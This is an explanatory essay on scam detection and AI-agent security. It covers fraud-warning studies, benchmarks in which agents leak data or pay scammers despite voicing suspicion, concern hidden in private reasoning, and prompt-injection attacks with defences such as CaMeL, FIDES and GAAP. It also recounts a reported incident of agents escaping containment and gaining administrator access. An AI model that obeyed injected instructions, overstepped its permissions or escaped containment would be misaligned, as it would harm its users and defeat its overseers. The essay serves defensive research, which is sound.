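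The messaging version works in more than 20 countries. On some newer phones, it uses a more capable model to look for gradual manipulation, such as a scammer feigning romance for a long time before suggesting an investment. Such a conversation may contain no message that looks suspicious on its own.

In October 2026 Google announced stronger, opt-in scam protection for Google Messages. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it uses larger models in the cloud to assess conversations with unknown senders. Google says nobody at the company can read the data. On supported phones, a model also checks unfamiliar links before the user opens them, and new warnings give people more time and context.

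Users can also turn on Advanced Protection, a single setting that tightens security across several Android apps. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) describes a new pause feature that turns the setting off for three hours and then restores it automatically. This is sensible for a safeguard that sometimes gets in the way, because people who would forget to turn it back on lose only three hours of protection. A scammer could still talk someone into pausing it.

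According to Google, Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total includes everything Android blocked or flagged as a possible scam or spam, so it contains false alarms and ordinary spam. It does not show how many scams got through. Google's help page *Use Scam Detection* warns that the feature cannot detect every scam call and that scammers constantly change their tactics.

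### Whether people act on warnings

A correct warning helps only if the person changes course. Google describes an IT professional who received a convincing call, apparently from his bank, about a suspicious charge. When his phone displayed a warning, he hung up, opened his bank's app and found no such charge. Companies tend to publicise their successes, but the story shows how even an unreliable warning can help, by prompting someone to check with a source the caller does not control.

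*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) measured the effect of warnings in an online experiment with a mock banking app. The 8,958 UK adults who completed it each faced three payments: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from a seller on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was fraudulent and contained clues that a careful reader could spot. The researchers rewarded participants for making the honest payments and avoiding the fraudulent one.

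When shown warnings like those banks already used, 22% of participants paid the fraudster. Adding text about the money they could lose reduced that share by less than a fifth. Prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, postponing it or calling the bank worked much better, reducing the share by 12 percentage points. But the buttons also reduced legitimate payments by 14 percentage points, from 57%.

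The most effective version of the app combined these buttons with warnings that appeared mainly on risky payments. With this version, only 4% of participants paid the fraudster, while the share of honest payments that participants completed fell only to 50%. Targeted warnings without the buttons did not significantly reduce fraud. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people who are already suspicious need a convenient way to stop.

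The experiment also produced some evidence that people learn to ignore warnings. The extra text had no significant effect when the fraud came third, even though participants spent only about seven minutes on each payment. Participants were also more careful by then, so there were fewer mistakes for the text to prevent. Without added protection, 27% fell for a fraud that came first and 18% for one that came third. But the combination of buttons and targeted warnings became more effective over the same period, cutting the 18% to 1%.

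Effects in real life are probably smaller. Participants knew that some payments might be fraudulent, and a third were, compared with about 1 in 10,000 payments in Ireland. Nobody was on the phone urging them to hurry. In some versions, the app also flagged honest payments as risky. These false alarms made no significant difference to fraud and slightly reduced honest payments, but three payments are too few to show how people respond after months of false alarms.

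Real victims may also trust the scammer more than the warning. Wen and colleagues interviewed 17 young people who had lost money to scams, and some had kept believing the scammer even while suspecting him of lying. They looked for information that confirmed their choice, even when other people told them it was a fraud. A payment company's pop-up has little influence on someone who thinks a new friend is offering them easy money. When Wen and colleagues redesigned the warnings and tested them in real use, more people heeded them and avoided losses.

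Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks* reports that only 33% of UK adults say they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Uganda IVR Fraud Policy Brief* says that general publicity campaigns make people more cautious without reliably improving their judgement, and that the effects fade within months.

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a scammer tricks the victim into sending the money. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* likewise recommends that UK banks save warnings for riskier payments and make the next step obvious. This favours a higher warning threshold than the one that looked best when every false alarm cost 50p, because each false alarm may also make the next correct warning less effective.

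### When no warning appears

A detector that misses a scam can leave the user worse off than having no detector, because she may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the message is safe.

She would be partly right. In the earlier example, only 10 of the 98,911 messages without a warning are scams, or about 1 in 9,900, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall. But suppose she is already suspicious of a particular message and puts the chance of a scam at 50%. If the detector then shows no warning, the chance falls to about 9%, which is still far too high for her to send someone her savings.

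The calculation also assumes that the detector catches 90% of scams like this one. If the scammer has already reworded his message on his own Android phone until the detector stopped flagging it, the lack of a warning on her phone is almost no evidence that the message is safe, and the chance of a scam is still about 50%.

When a detector runs on the phone, a scammer can easily test reworded messages against it in private. If the model ran in the cloud, the company could notice someone submitting slight variations of the same scam, but it would be less able to do so if it could not read the messages, as Google says of its new service. Scammers are still limited in how they can reword a message, because it must persuade someone to pay.

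*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Google Safe Browsing, a widely used service that warns people about dangerous websites. In that research, the service flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, which are fake pages that collect passwords and other personal data, and it took 4.5 days on average to flag the ones it caught. The lack of a warning is therefore only weak evidence that a site is safe.

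Whether a scam detector does more harm than good depends on how many scams it misses and how much people rely on it. Suppose 5 in every 100 people who receive a certain scam would pay without a detector, and a warning reduces this to 2 in 100. If the detector flags 90 of 100 such messages, an average of 1.8 of the 90 people warned would pay. Even if the other ten trust the message more because they saw no warning, about a third of them would have to pay before the detector increased the total number of people who pay.

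Now suppose scammers have found wordings that get past the detector 80% of the time. Of every 100 people, 20 see a warning, and about 0.4 of those 20 pay. The detector then increases the total number who pay if the share who pay among the other 80 rises from 5% to more than 5.75%. So a weak detector can do harm even if it makes people only slightly less careful. An agent should therefore never put a green tick next to a message just because its detector found nothing.

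### Agents that notice a scam and continue

Wu and colleagues describe a fake shop that copied the supermarket chain ALDI and appeared as the top sponsored result in a Google search for a television on wheels. When a person asks an agent to buy the television, the agent fills in the payment form and may be the only one of the two to see the shop's odd web address and fake seals of approval.

*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with personal data in this position. Its benchmark, Scammer4U, has 91 fake websites and ten honest ones for comparison. The agents received a profile that included a US social security number, a payment card and a password. They ran on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash or Llama 4 Scout, in about 7,500 sessions altogether.

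When the agents had no instructions about privacy, they sent highly sensitive data to the attacker in 73% of sessions. The rate ranged from 55% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 93% for Gemini 3 Flash. The average fell to 62% with a one-line reminder, 52% with a checklist of phishing signs, and 49% with an instruction to stop and consider the site's safety before submitting anything. Llama 4 Scout hardly improved and still leaked data in 77% of sessions with the last instruction. Before the experiment, Roy and colleagues had said they would drop their claim that prompts were insufficient if any prompt cut the average by 30 points, but the largest reduction was 23 points.

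Roy and colleagues report that, even with the strongest instruction, agents submitted highly sensitive data in 35.9% of sessions where their reasoning flagged the site as suspicious, compared with 66.1% where they voiced no suspicion. In one session, Llama 4 Scout submitted a social security number and card details, then said that the task seemed complete and that the site was probably a scam. A safeguard that relied on agents voicing suspicion would therefore have let many leaks through.

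Most of the fake sites came in pairs that differed in one feature, so that Roy and colleagues could measure that feature's effect. Countdown timers and other signs of urgency, which work well on people, had no significant effect on the agents. Whether a prompt injection was visible on the page or hidden in its code also made little difference. A scam doesn't need a prompt injection, and Schlichtkrull explains that defences which look for hidden instructions miss attacks that consist only of false claims.

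Wu and colleagues tested newer models on copies of 363 reported scam websites, with 53 legitimate sites for comparison. They gave each agent an ordinary task, such as booking a rental, and recorded whether it took the step the scammer wanted. In a separate test, they asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam.

| Model | Took the scammer's final step | Recognised the scam when asked | Called an honest site a scam when asked |
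|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 6% |

How well a model detected scams when asked poorly predicted whether it would fall for them while working as an agent. Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised the fewest scams when asked, but four of the other five models fell for at least as many while working. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% of the scams when asked but fell for more than a third while working. When asked directly, the agents identified 95% of the sites that had fooled them. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* describes the same gap in agents that can use email and password vaults.

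In 220 of the 492 runs in which an agent took the scammer's final step, the agent had explicitly named a specific risk beforehand. One agent paid a fee of 200 roubles to withdraw a bonus of 100. Agents that expressed concern but went ahead usually cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. The concern often appeared only in the model's private reasoning, so a monitor that read only its visible responses would have missed it.

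The agents in this study went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The 2% figure is very different from the leak rates Roy and colleagues measured, perhaps because the models in this study were newer, but the websites and instructions also differed.

Wu and colleagues gave three models a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams and that they should check before paying or sharing details. Without the warning, the models were deceived about 25% of the time on average. The warning cut that rate by 24 points, but it also lowered the share of tasks they completed on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

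This is good evidence that developers should include such a warning. But the websites came from scams aimed at people, and nobody revised them to deceive an agent that had received the warning. Wu and colleagues also made sure that a clue appeared before the final step, adding one to about half the sites, whereas a fake shop outside the study may show no clue until the goods fail to arrive.

Outside information can help in those cases. Schlichtkrull asked 19 models whether to pass on misleading documents to a user. GPT-4.1 passed on 90% of them with no protection, 45% when given a fact-check, 25% when given a warning about the source and 7% when given both. But agents may not look for this information themselves. When Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

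### Advice and permission

In the earlier example, 5 in 100 people would pay the scam without help, and the detector flags 90% of such messages. If the detector only warns people, and they remain just as careful when no warning appears, about 2.3 in 100 pay, of whom 1.8 ignore a warning and 0.5 receive none. If an agent instead pays every request that the detector does not flag, it pays 10 in 100, twice as many as people with no detector. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but people's own doubts would have stopped most of the scams it missed.

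A real agent also applies some judgement, and it may do better than a trusting person. In the banking experiment, 22% of participants paid the fraudster, and Wu and colleagues did not test people on their websites. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas people differ in what they fall for. A scammer who finds a page that one agent accepts can therefore use it against everyone who has that agent.

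False alarms also do more harm when the detector controls the action. An unnecessary warning takes a minute to dismiss, but an agent that refuses to act on every flagged request could leave a legitimate bill unpaid. Raising the threshold for flagging requests to avoid this lets more scams through. The agent could instead ask the user to approve each flagged payment, but she may learn to approve them without reading them.

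Roy and colleagues conclude that something outside the agent's reasoning must check what the agent submits. Wu and colleagues suggest checking the terms of a transaction before the final step, since a user who agreed to rent a flat may not have agreed to an extra deposit the website demanded. These checks can be exact when they test something narrower than whether there is a scam, such as whether the payee or the amount differs from what the user approved.

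Android already uses a check of this kind on callers who claim to be from a bank. According to Pogorelec, it works with participating banking apps to find out whether the bank placed the call, and if the bank did not, the phone hangs up and alerts the user. Android can safely end the call without asking her because the bank has a record of whether it made the call. No such record exists for a stranger offering an investment, so the detector should warn her and leave the decision to her. An agent should not send the money just because the same detector gave no warning.

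## An office assistant that reads messages from strangers

Unlike a scam warning, which leaves the decision to the user, an office assistant acts for her by reading incoming mail, looking things up in private files and sending replies. The owner of a furniture workshop might tell her assistant, "Find Dana's latest email, look up the delivery date she's asking about in the orders file, and reply to her." Dana is a customer, and the orders file holds every customer's name, address and prices. Anyone can email the workshop, and the assistant will read the message while it has access to that file.

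Suppose Dana's email ends with a line telling the assistant to send the whole orders file to another address. Dana may not have written that line. Someone could have taken over her account, or she could have forwarded a message without reading to the end. If the assistant obeys, the attacker has succeeded with a prompt injection, without breaking into the workshop's computers. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the attack indirect when, as here, the text reaches the agent through material it retrieves. They cite incidents in which attackers used injected text to get into private code repositories.

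The attack works because a language model receives the owner's request and Dana's email as a single stream of text. Developers can mark where the email starts and ends, but the model has only learned to give those marks some weight. Databases once had a similar weakness when programs pasted a visitor's text into a command, and engineers fixed it by sending the two separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by Christodorescu, Fernandes and others, lists as an open question whether anyone can build a practical language model that provably keeps instructions and data apart.

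Most users would not want an assistant that ignored every instruction in their mail. In an example from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The agent has to follow Alice's instructions, which are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those recent emails then asks it to forward the inbox to a stranger. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that a welcome change of plan differs from an attack in who wrote the text that prompted it and in how far it changes the task. But agents often cannot reliably tell who wrote a piece of text.

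An injection can look like an ordinary instruction. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) used ten tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat work. In each task the agent had to read something another person had written, such as a bill or a calendar event. AgentDojo's standard attack, a message that claims to come from the user, failed in all 40 runs with every model. The models acted most often on plain instructions from third parties.

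### Training, filters and judges

Developers usually start by training the model on examples of injected text so that it learns to carry on with the user's task. They may also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, run a classifier over incoming messages, or have a second model judge each action before it happens. All of these are probabilistic safeguards.

Some developers publish failure rates in system cards, which report tests of a new model. VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attack, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed even without safeguards.

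If attempts against the screen-based agent had been independent, an attacker would have needed only eight to reach 78.6%. The actual rise was slower, which suggests that some test cases took few attempts to break and others took many. The safeguards helped, but an attacker who sent 200 emails would still have succeeded more often than not. The clean result for coding does not carry over to an office assistant, which works in a different environment.

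Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside company. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five models on 949 tasks adapted from AgentDojo, each containing one attack. Without outside protection, GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 36.1% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt. In a large public competition earlier in 2026, people found successful attacks on every leading model tested.

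*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much adaptation matters. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues used programs that generated attacks, tested them on the defended system, and repeatedly altered the promising ones. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

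Most of the defences then failed in over 90% of test cases. Two methods, one that marks untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request, had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. These figures count cases in which the attacker succeeded after many tries, so they are not directly comparable with the 17.8% for a single attempt. On a smaller set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

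The search against the classifiers had access to each one's confidence score, while a stranger emailing the workshop learns only whether a reply arrives. But the stranger can buy the same assistant and practise on it in private. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of defence because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks, which is a good reason for the workshop to have one.

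### Turning the request into a program

Debenedetti and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 with CaMeL, which limits what an injection can achieve even if it fools a model. CaMeL uses two models, following an idea that the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023. The privileged model sees the owner's request and a description of the available tools, but never the email. It writes a short program, which for the workshop might have these steps:

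1. Find the latest email from Dana's address in the contacts list.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the order number from that email.
3. Look up that order in the orders file and take the delivery date.
4. Send the date to Dana's address.

The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools, so it cannot send anything. An interpreter, ordinary code that executes the program line by line, stores the order number and records where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change only the value that model returns.

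The line asking for the whole orders file has no effect because the program contains no step that sends the file. An attacker could still make the quarantined model return a different order number. The program would then look up another customer's order and try to email its delivery date to Dana's address. The policy would stop that email if it allowed each order's details to go only to the customer who placed the order, but not if it allowed any customer to receive any delivery date.

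Security engineers call protecting the agent's steps control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues define it to mean that the agent may take only the steps in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. The plan can contain branches, such as "if Dana asks about delivery, send the date; otherwise, tell me". A dishonest email can influence which branch the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one.

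This guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which each agent used CaMeL. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it and passed the summary to a notification agent to send to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinator copied it into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated everything in that request as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

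Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that whenever agents pass each other requests this way, can use their tools freely and have at least one tool that returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text change the plan. They propose sending instructions and data between agents in separate fields, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate fields.

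The interpreter can also have bugs. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a lawyer. When the email doesn't mention one, the value stays "no", and CaMeL's interpreter may treat it as trusted even though it depends on the email. Garby and colleagues pointed out this flaw, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version has the same flaw.

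### Labelling what the assistant reads

CaMeL's tracking of where data came from is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and restricts where labelled data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built around such labels. One label marks whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it.

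Labels combine by fixed rules. If any input is untrusted, so is the result, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. For example, if the owner and her accountant may read a price list, and the owner and Dana may read an email, only the owner may read a text based on both.

FIDES enforces two main policies. The assistant may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and a message may contain only data that all its recipients may read. The second policy alone would limit what an email could reveal, but it would not stop an injection from making the assistant send one. A developer can loosen the first policy for particular fields, such as by allowing untrusted text in a message's body while still requiring that the decision to send it and the choice of recipient come from trusted data.

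The main model in FIDES chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing the whole program at the start. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than anything already in the model's context, FIDES stores the data in memory and shows the model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The model can pass email 1 to another tool without reading it.

Some tasks depend on what the email says. Costa and colleagues describe a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. An isolated model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. A policy can allow the main model to see that answer, because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and names, and the main model passes them to the calendar without seeing them. A stranger could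 still put a false meeting in the calendar, but couldn't use the email to make the agent do anything else.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding data cut this to 21, and adding the policy checks cut it to zero. GPT-4o is old and would probably do worse than current models without protection, but the policy checks do not depend on how well the model resists injections.

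### Why labels spread

Without some way of hiding data, labels soon make an agent useless. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's email and then, in the same conversation, its owner asks it to rebook a delivery van. The stranger's text is still in the model's context, so FIDES would class the decision to book as untrusted and block it. The list of permitted readers also shrinks as the assistant reads more. After it has read the price list and Dana's email, it can't send any message to Dana or the accountant, even one that uses nothing from either document.

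The rule has to be this strict because a language model can use everything it has read to produce each new word. Nobody can yet prove that a particular email did not influence a particular sentence, so the safe choice is to give the sentence the restrictions of every input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result label explosion.

The table shows how many harmless tasks an agent completed in Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o. The middle row shows the results for an ordinary agent that reads everything it retrieves, with the policies applied.

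| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Travel is an exception because the policies allowed many travel actions even after the agent had read untrusted text. FIDES did worse there partly because GPT-4o confused the names of stored data. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

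Hiding data helps only if the main model doesn't need to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this use of a second model as a way to keep the main model's label from becoming too restrictive. A developer can also let a person approve an exception, such as releasing one delivery date from a confidential file. Researchers are looking for ways to estimate how much each input influenced an output, but an estimate would make the label uncertain.

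### Asking the user who may know what

CaMeL and FIDES rely on someone to decide in advance which data is trusted and who may see it. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that instead collects permissions from the user while the agent works. GAAP treats the model, the user's prompt and everything the agent reads as possibly hostile. It guarantees only that private data will not go to anyone the user hasn't approved.

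When the assistant first tries to send Dana something from the orders file, GAAP pauses and asks the owner whether the contents of that file may go to Dana's address. It stores her answer and doesn't ask again. GAAP also treats the model's provider as an outside party, so it needs permission before passing the file to the model.

GAAP also keeps a log of what it has shared. If the agent gives an airline the user's passport number to check in for a flight, the airline's confirmation may contain it. GAAP therefore labels the confirmation as possibly containing the number, and asks the user before the agent forwards it to a friend.

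The owner should think carefully before approving, because GAAP labels text from a file with the file's name. Permission to share the orders file with Dana therefore covers the whole file, and an attacker who controls Dana's account could use an injection to get the rest of its contents. The owner could approve sharing only once, but even that one email might contain more than the delivery date. Keeping each customer's orders in a separate file would solve the problem.

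Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the model. All seven succeeded on some tasks against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded against GAAP. They also tested two defences that rely on a model's judgement. In one, a second model read everything the agent had read and allowed or refused each tool call. In the other, called Conseca, an isolated model wrote rules for the task from trusted information, and code enforced them. Each defence let five of the seven attacks succeed on some tasks. Both had trouble stopping attackers who hid private data in tool calls that looked like part of the job.

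GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task over 100 tasks, compared with 0.2 for Conseca. Without stored permissions, GAAP would have averaged 3.8 questions per task, and one early task would have needed 57. Conseca asks fewer questions because its model often classifies sharing as safe. GAAP's extra questions are a drawback because a tired user may answer carelessly, and GAAP will enforce whatever she answers.

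### The cost in finished work

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. If Dana writes that she has two orders and doesn't know which one is late, a program written for a single order number will probably fail, whereas an ordinary agent would look up both. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from steps the plan did not cover.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing comparably to an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Progent and SecureClaw, which check each tool call but let the model keep choosing its steps, completed 59 each, though neither stopped every attack. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, which may have lowered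 its score.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points from using CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This suggests that better models write better plans, but Stanley and colleagues found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5. Better models may not remove the loss unless developers also adapt CaMeL to them.

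GAAP lets the agent make a new plan after seeing some results, and carries the labels over to it. It did about as well as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, and about 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require unexpected steps. AgentDyn's developers report that CaMeL completed none of those tasks. However, running both benchmarks with GAAP cost 2.9 times as much as with the unprotected agent, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. Few people would mind waiting three minutes for the assistant to send an email to Dana, but they might mind during a live conversation with it.

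A secure assistant should refuse some of the lost tasks. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as making a payment. FIDES blocks these tasks because an attacker could have written the file. The benchmark counts this as a failure, and a user who knows who wrote the file would too, but FIDES is right to stop the payment if the file came from a stranger.

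### False replies and wrong policies

None of these systems guarantees that what the assistant writes is true. Costa and colleagues point out that if a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of them can contain an instruction for the isolated model to return an empty summary. FIDES will still send that summary to the right person. A developer could also require the text of every message to come from trusted data, but then the assistant could no longer summarise mail from strangers.

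*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a similar case from a system that checks data flows in the agent's code. A user asked the agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack, but the researchers argued that the policy allows public reviews to reach the user. Costa and colleagues likewise excluded attacks that only changed text when they counted zero successful attacks against FIDES. Excluding these attacks is fair when testing the policies, but a user who relies on the text could still make a bad decision.

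Mistakes can also get through without an attacker. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinating agent had written its program before seeing the data, so it carried on with the wrong dates. In the workshop, the same failure could give Dana the delivery date of her previous order.

GAAP's guarantee is narrower because it covers only secrecy. An injection could make the assistant delete the owner's calendar, and GAAP would allow the deletion as long as no private data went to anyone she had not approved. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with systems that protect the plan.

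A policy can also miss a route by which data leaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a web page or document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. A policy that controlled only outgoing email would not have stopped this. FIDES does not prevent small leaks through the order in which an agent uses its tools, because a rule strict enough to prevent them would block too much useful work.

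### Whether to trust the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it. The trusted computing base would contain the operating system, the reference monitor, the policy and any labels, but no model. Training can reduce how often the model attempts a forbidden action, but such actions must remain impossible even if the model has been fooled or has harmful aims of its own.

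CaMeL and FIDES only partly meet this standard. Both assume that the user's request is honest and that the model planning the work is trustworthy. If CaMeL's privileged model misreads the request and writes a program that sends Dana's order to Diana, the interpreter will run it unless the policy forbids that email. GAAP does not depend on any model being trustworthy, but it protects less.

Even a good model may need outside protection such as CaMeL, because resisting fixed attacks is weak evidence that it will resist an attacker who adapts, as Nasr and colleagues showed. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark with no outside protection, while adding CaMeL to a strong model lost more than a tenth of the tasks on another benchmark. An owner who judged by those results alone would leave CaMeL out. Adding a second model as a judge doesn't rule out adaptive attacks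 either, because an attacker can search for text that fools both models.

Sceptics of containment answer that it has bugs of its own and that capable agents will find them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident at OpenAI, which was testing agents in separate closed environments with some of the models' safeguards switched off. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents communicated with each other and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

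The position paper replies that the containment was incomplete. OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but the download service could still make requests on the agents' behalf. This explanation is convincing, but almost any escape can be explained afterwards as a rule that somebody failed to apply everywhere, and nobody knows how many such gaps remain in other systems. The paper's better argument is that a correctly enforced rule blocks a forbidden action however an attacker words the next message, while retraining a model to fix the problem gives no such assurance.

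Users may also want back the abilities that security measures remove. GAAP restores the ability to replan partway through a task. Progent lets a model propose wider permissions as a task develops, and code checks each proposal. Any update that would allow something new needs approval, but only 6% of proposed updates needed it in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, but each approval gives an attacker another chance to mislead whoever grants it.

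Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between flexibility and security, and favour combining protections inside and outside the model. On this view, the realistic aim is to reduce the risk through several layers of protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also supports combining them, provided something other than the model authorises every protected action. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about which actions should require that authorisation and how much lost work is acceptable.

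It is fairly clear that the workshop's assistant should send details from the orders file only to the customer who placed the order. Ordinary code outside the model should enforce this, using labels on the file's contents. The owner loses little, because she would rarely want to send one customer's details to another. An ordinary model with a filter can handle mail that doesn't involve the file, or the owner could leave reading strangers' mail to an agent that can't send anything. Dana may still occasionally get a wrong delivery date, but she can write back and ask.

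## Sharing documents when a classifier must judge what is secret

The workshop's owner could protect her orders file with an exact rule because she knew everything in it was confidential. Most of her other files have no label to show whether they are confidential. Suppose she asks an agent to send a timber supplier the drawings, notes and messages needed to quote for a job, but not to send any file that contains confidential material, such as a customer's address or a rival supplier's prices. That rule is exact, but ordinary code can't tell whether a page of meeting notes gives away a rival's prices, so the owner has to rely on a classifier, which will sometimes be wrong.

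A miss does more harm here than in a scam warning because the agent sends the file without asking her. It does less harm than a leak from the hospital because a supplier who wants her business would probably delete a file if she asked. So she may accept a small risk, as long as she knows how large it is.

### An exact rule with uncertain facts

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a reference monitor whose policies are written in Datalog, a language for rules that derive new facts from known ones. One rule blocks any action that sends sensitive data to an outsider and was influenced by untrusted text. Another marks anything that depends on sensitive data as sensitive. Datalog can apply this second rule to its own results, so it tracks a secret through any number of copies and summaries.

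FORGE guarantees that no forbidden action happens if every action passes through the monitor and the facts the monitor receives are true. A fallible classifier cannot ensure that those facts are always true.

A developer could set a threshold to turn each of the classifier's scores into a yes or a no. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* gives an example of how this can go wrong. An agent tries to pass two of its user's messages to an outside service, which the policy forbids if either message refers to a certain company. One message contains unreleased revenue figures for "Project Horizon", and the other is a request for a press release for an investor call. Neither names the company, and a classifier gives the first a 0.45 chance of referring to it and the second a 0.25 chance. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor treats both messages as harmless and allows the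 action.

But the policy depends on whether at least one message refers to the company. If the two are independent, the chance of this is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59, but they may well not be. If the second message refers to the company only when the first one does, the chance is 0.45. If they never both refer to it, the chance is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. Without information about how the messages are related, a monitor can only bound the risk between 0.45 and 0.70. To be safe, it should use 0.70 and block the action.

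A 50% threshold is unrealistically high, but lower thresholds have the same problem. Suppose the owner lets the agent share any file with less than a 5% risk of being confidential, and the agent combines ten files with a 4% risk each. The chance that the package contains something confidential is about 34% if the risks are independent, and could be as high as 40% otherwise.

### Measuring how often a tool fails

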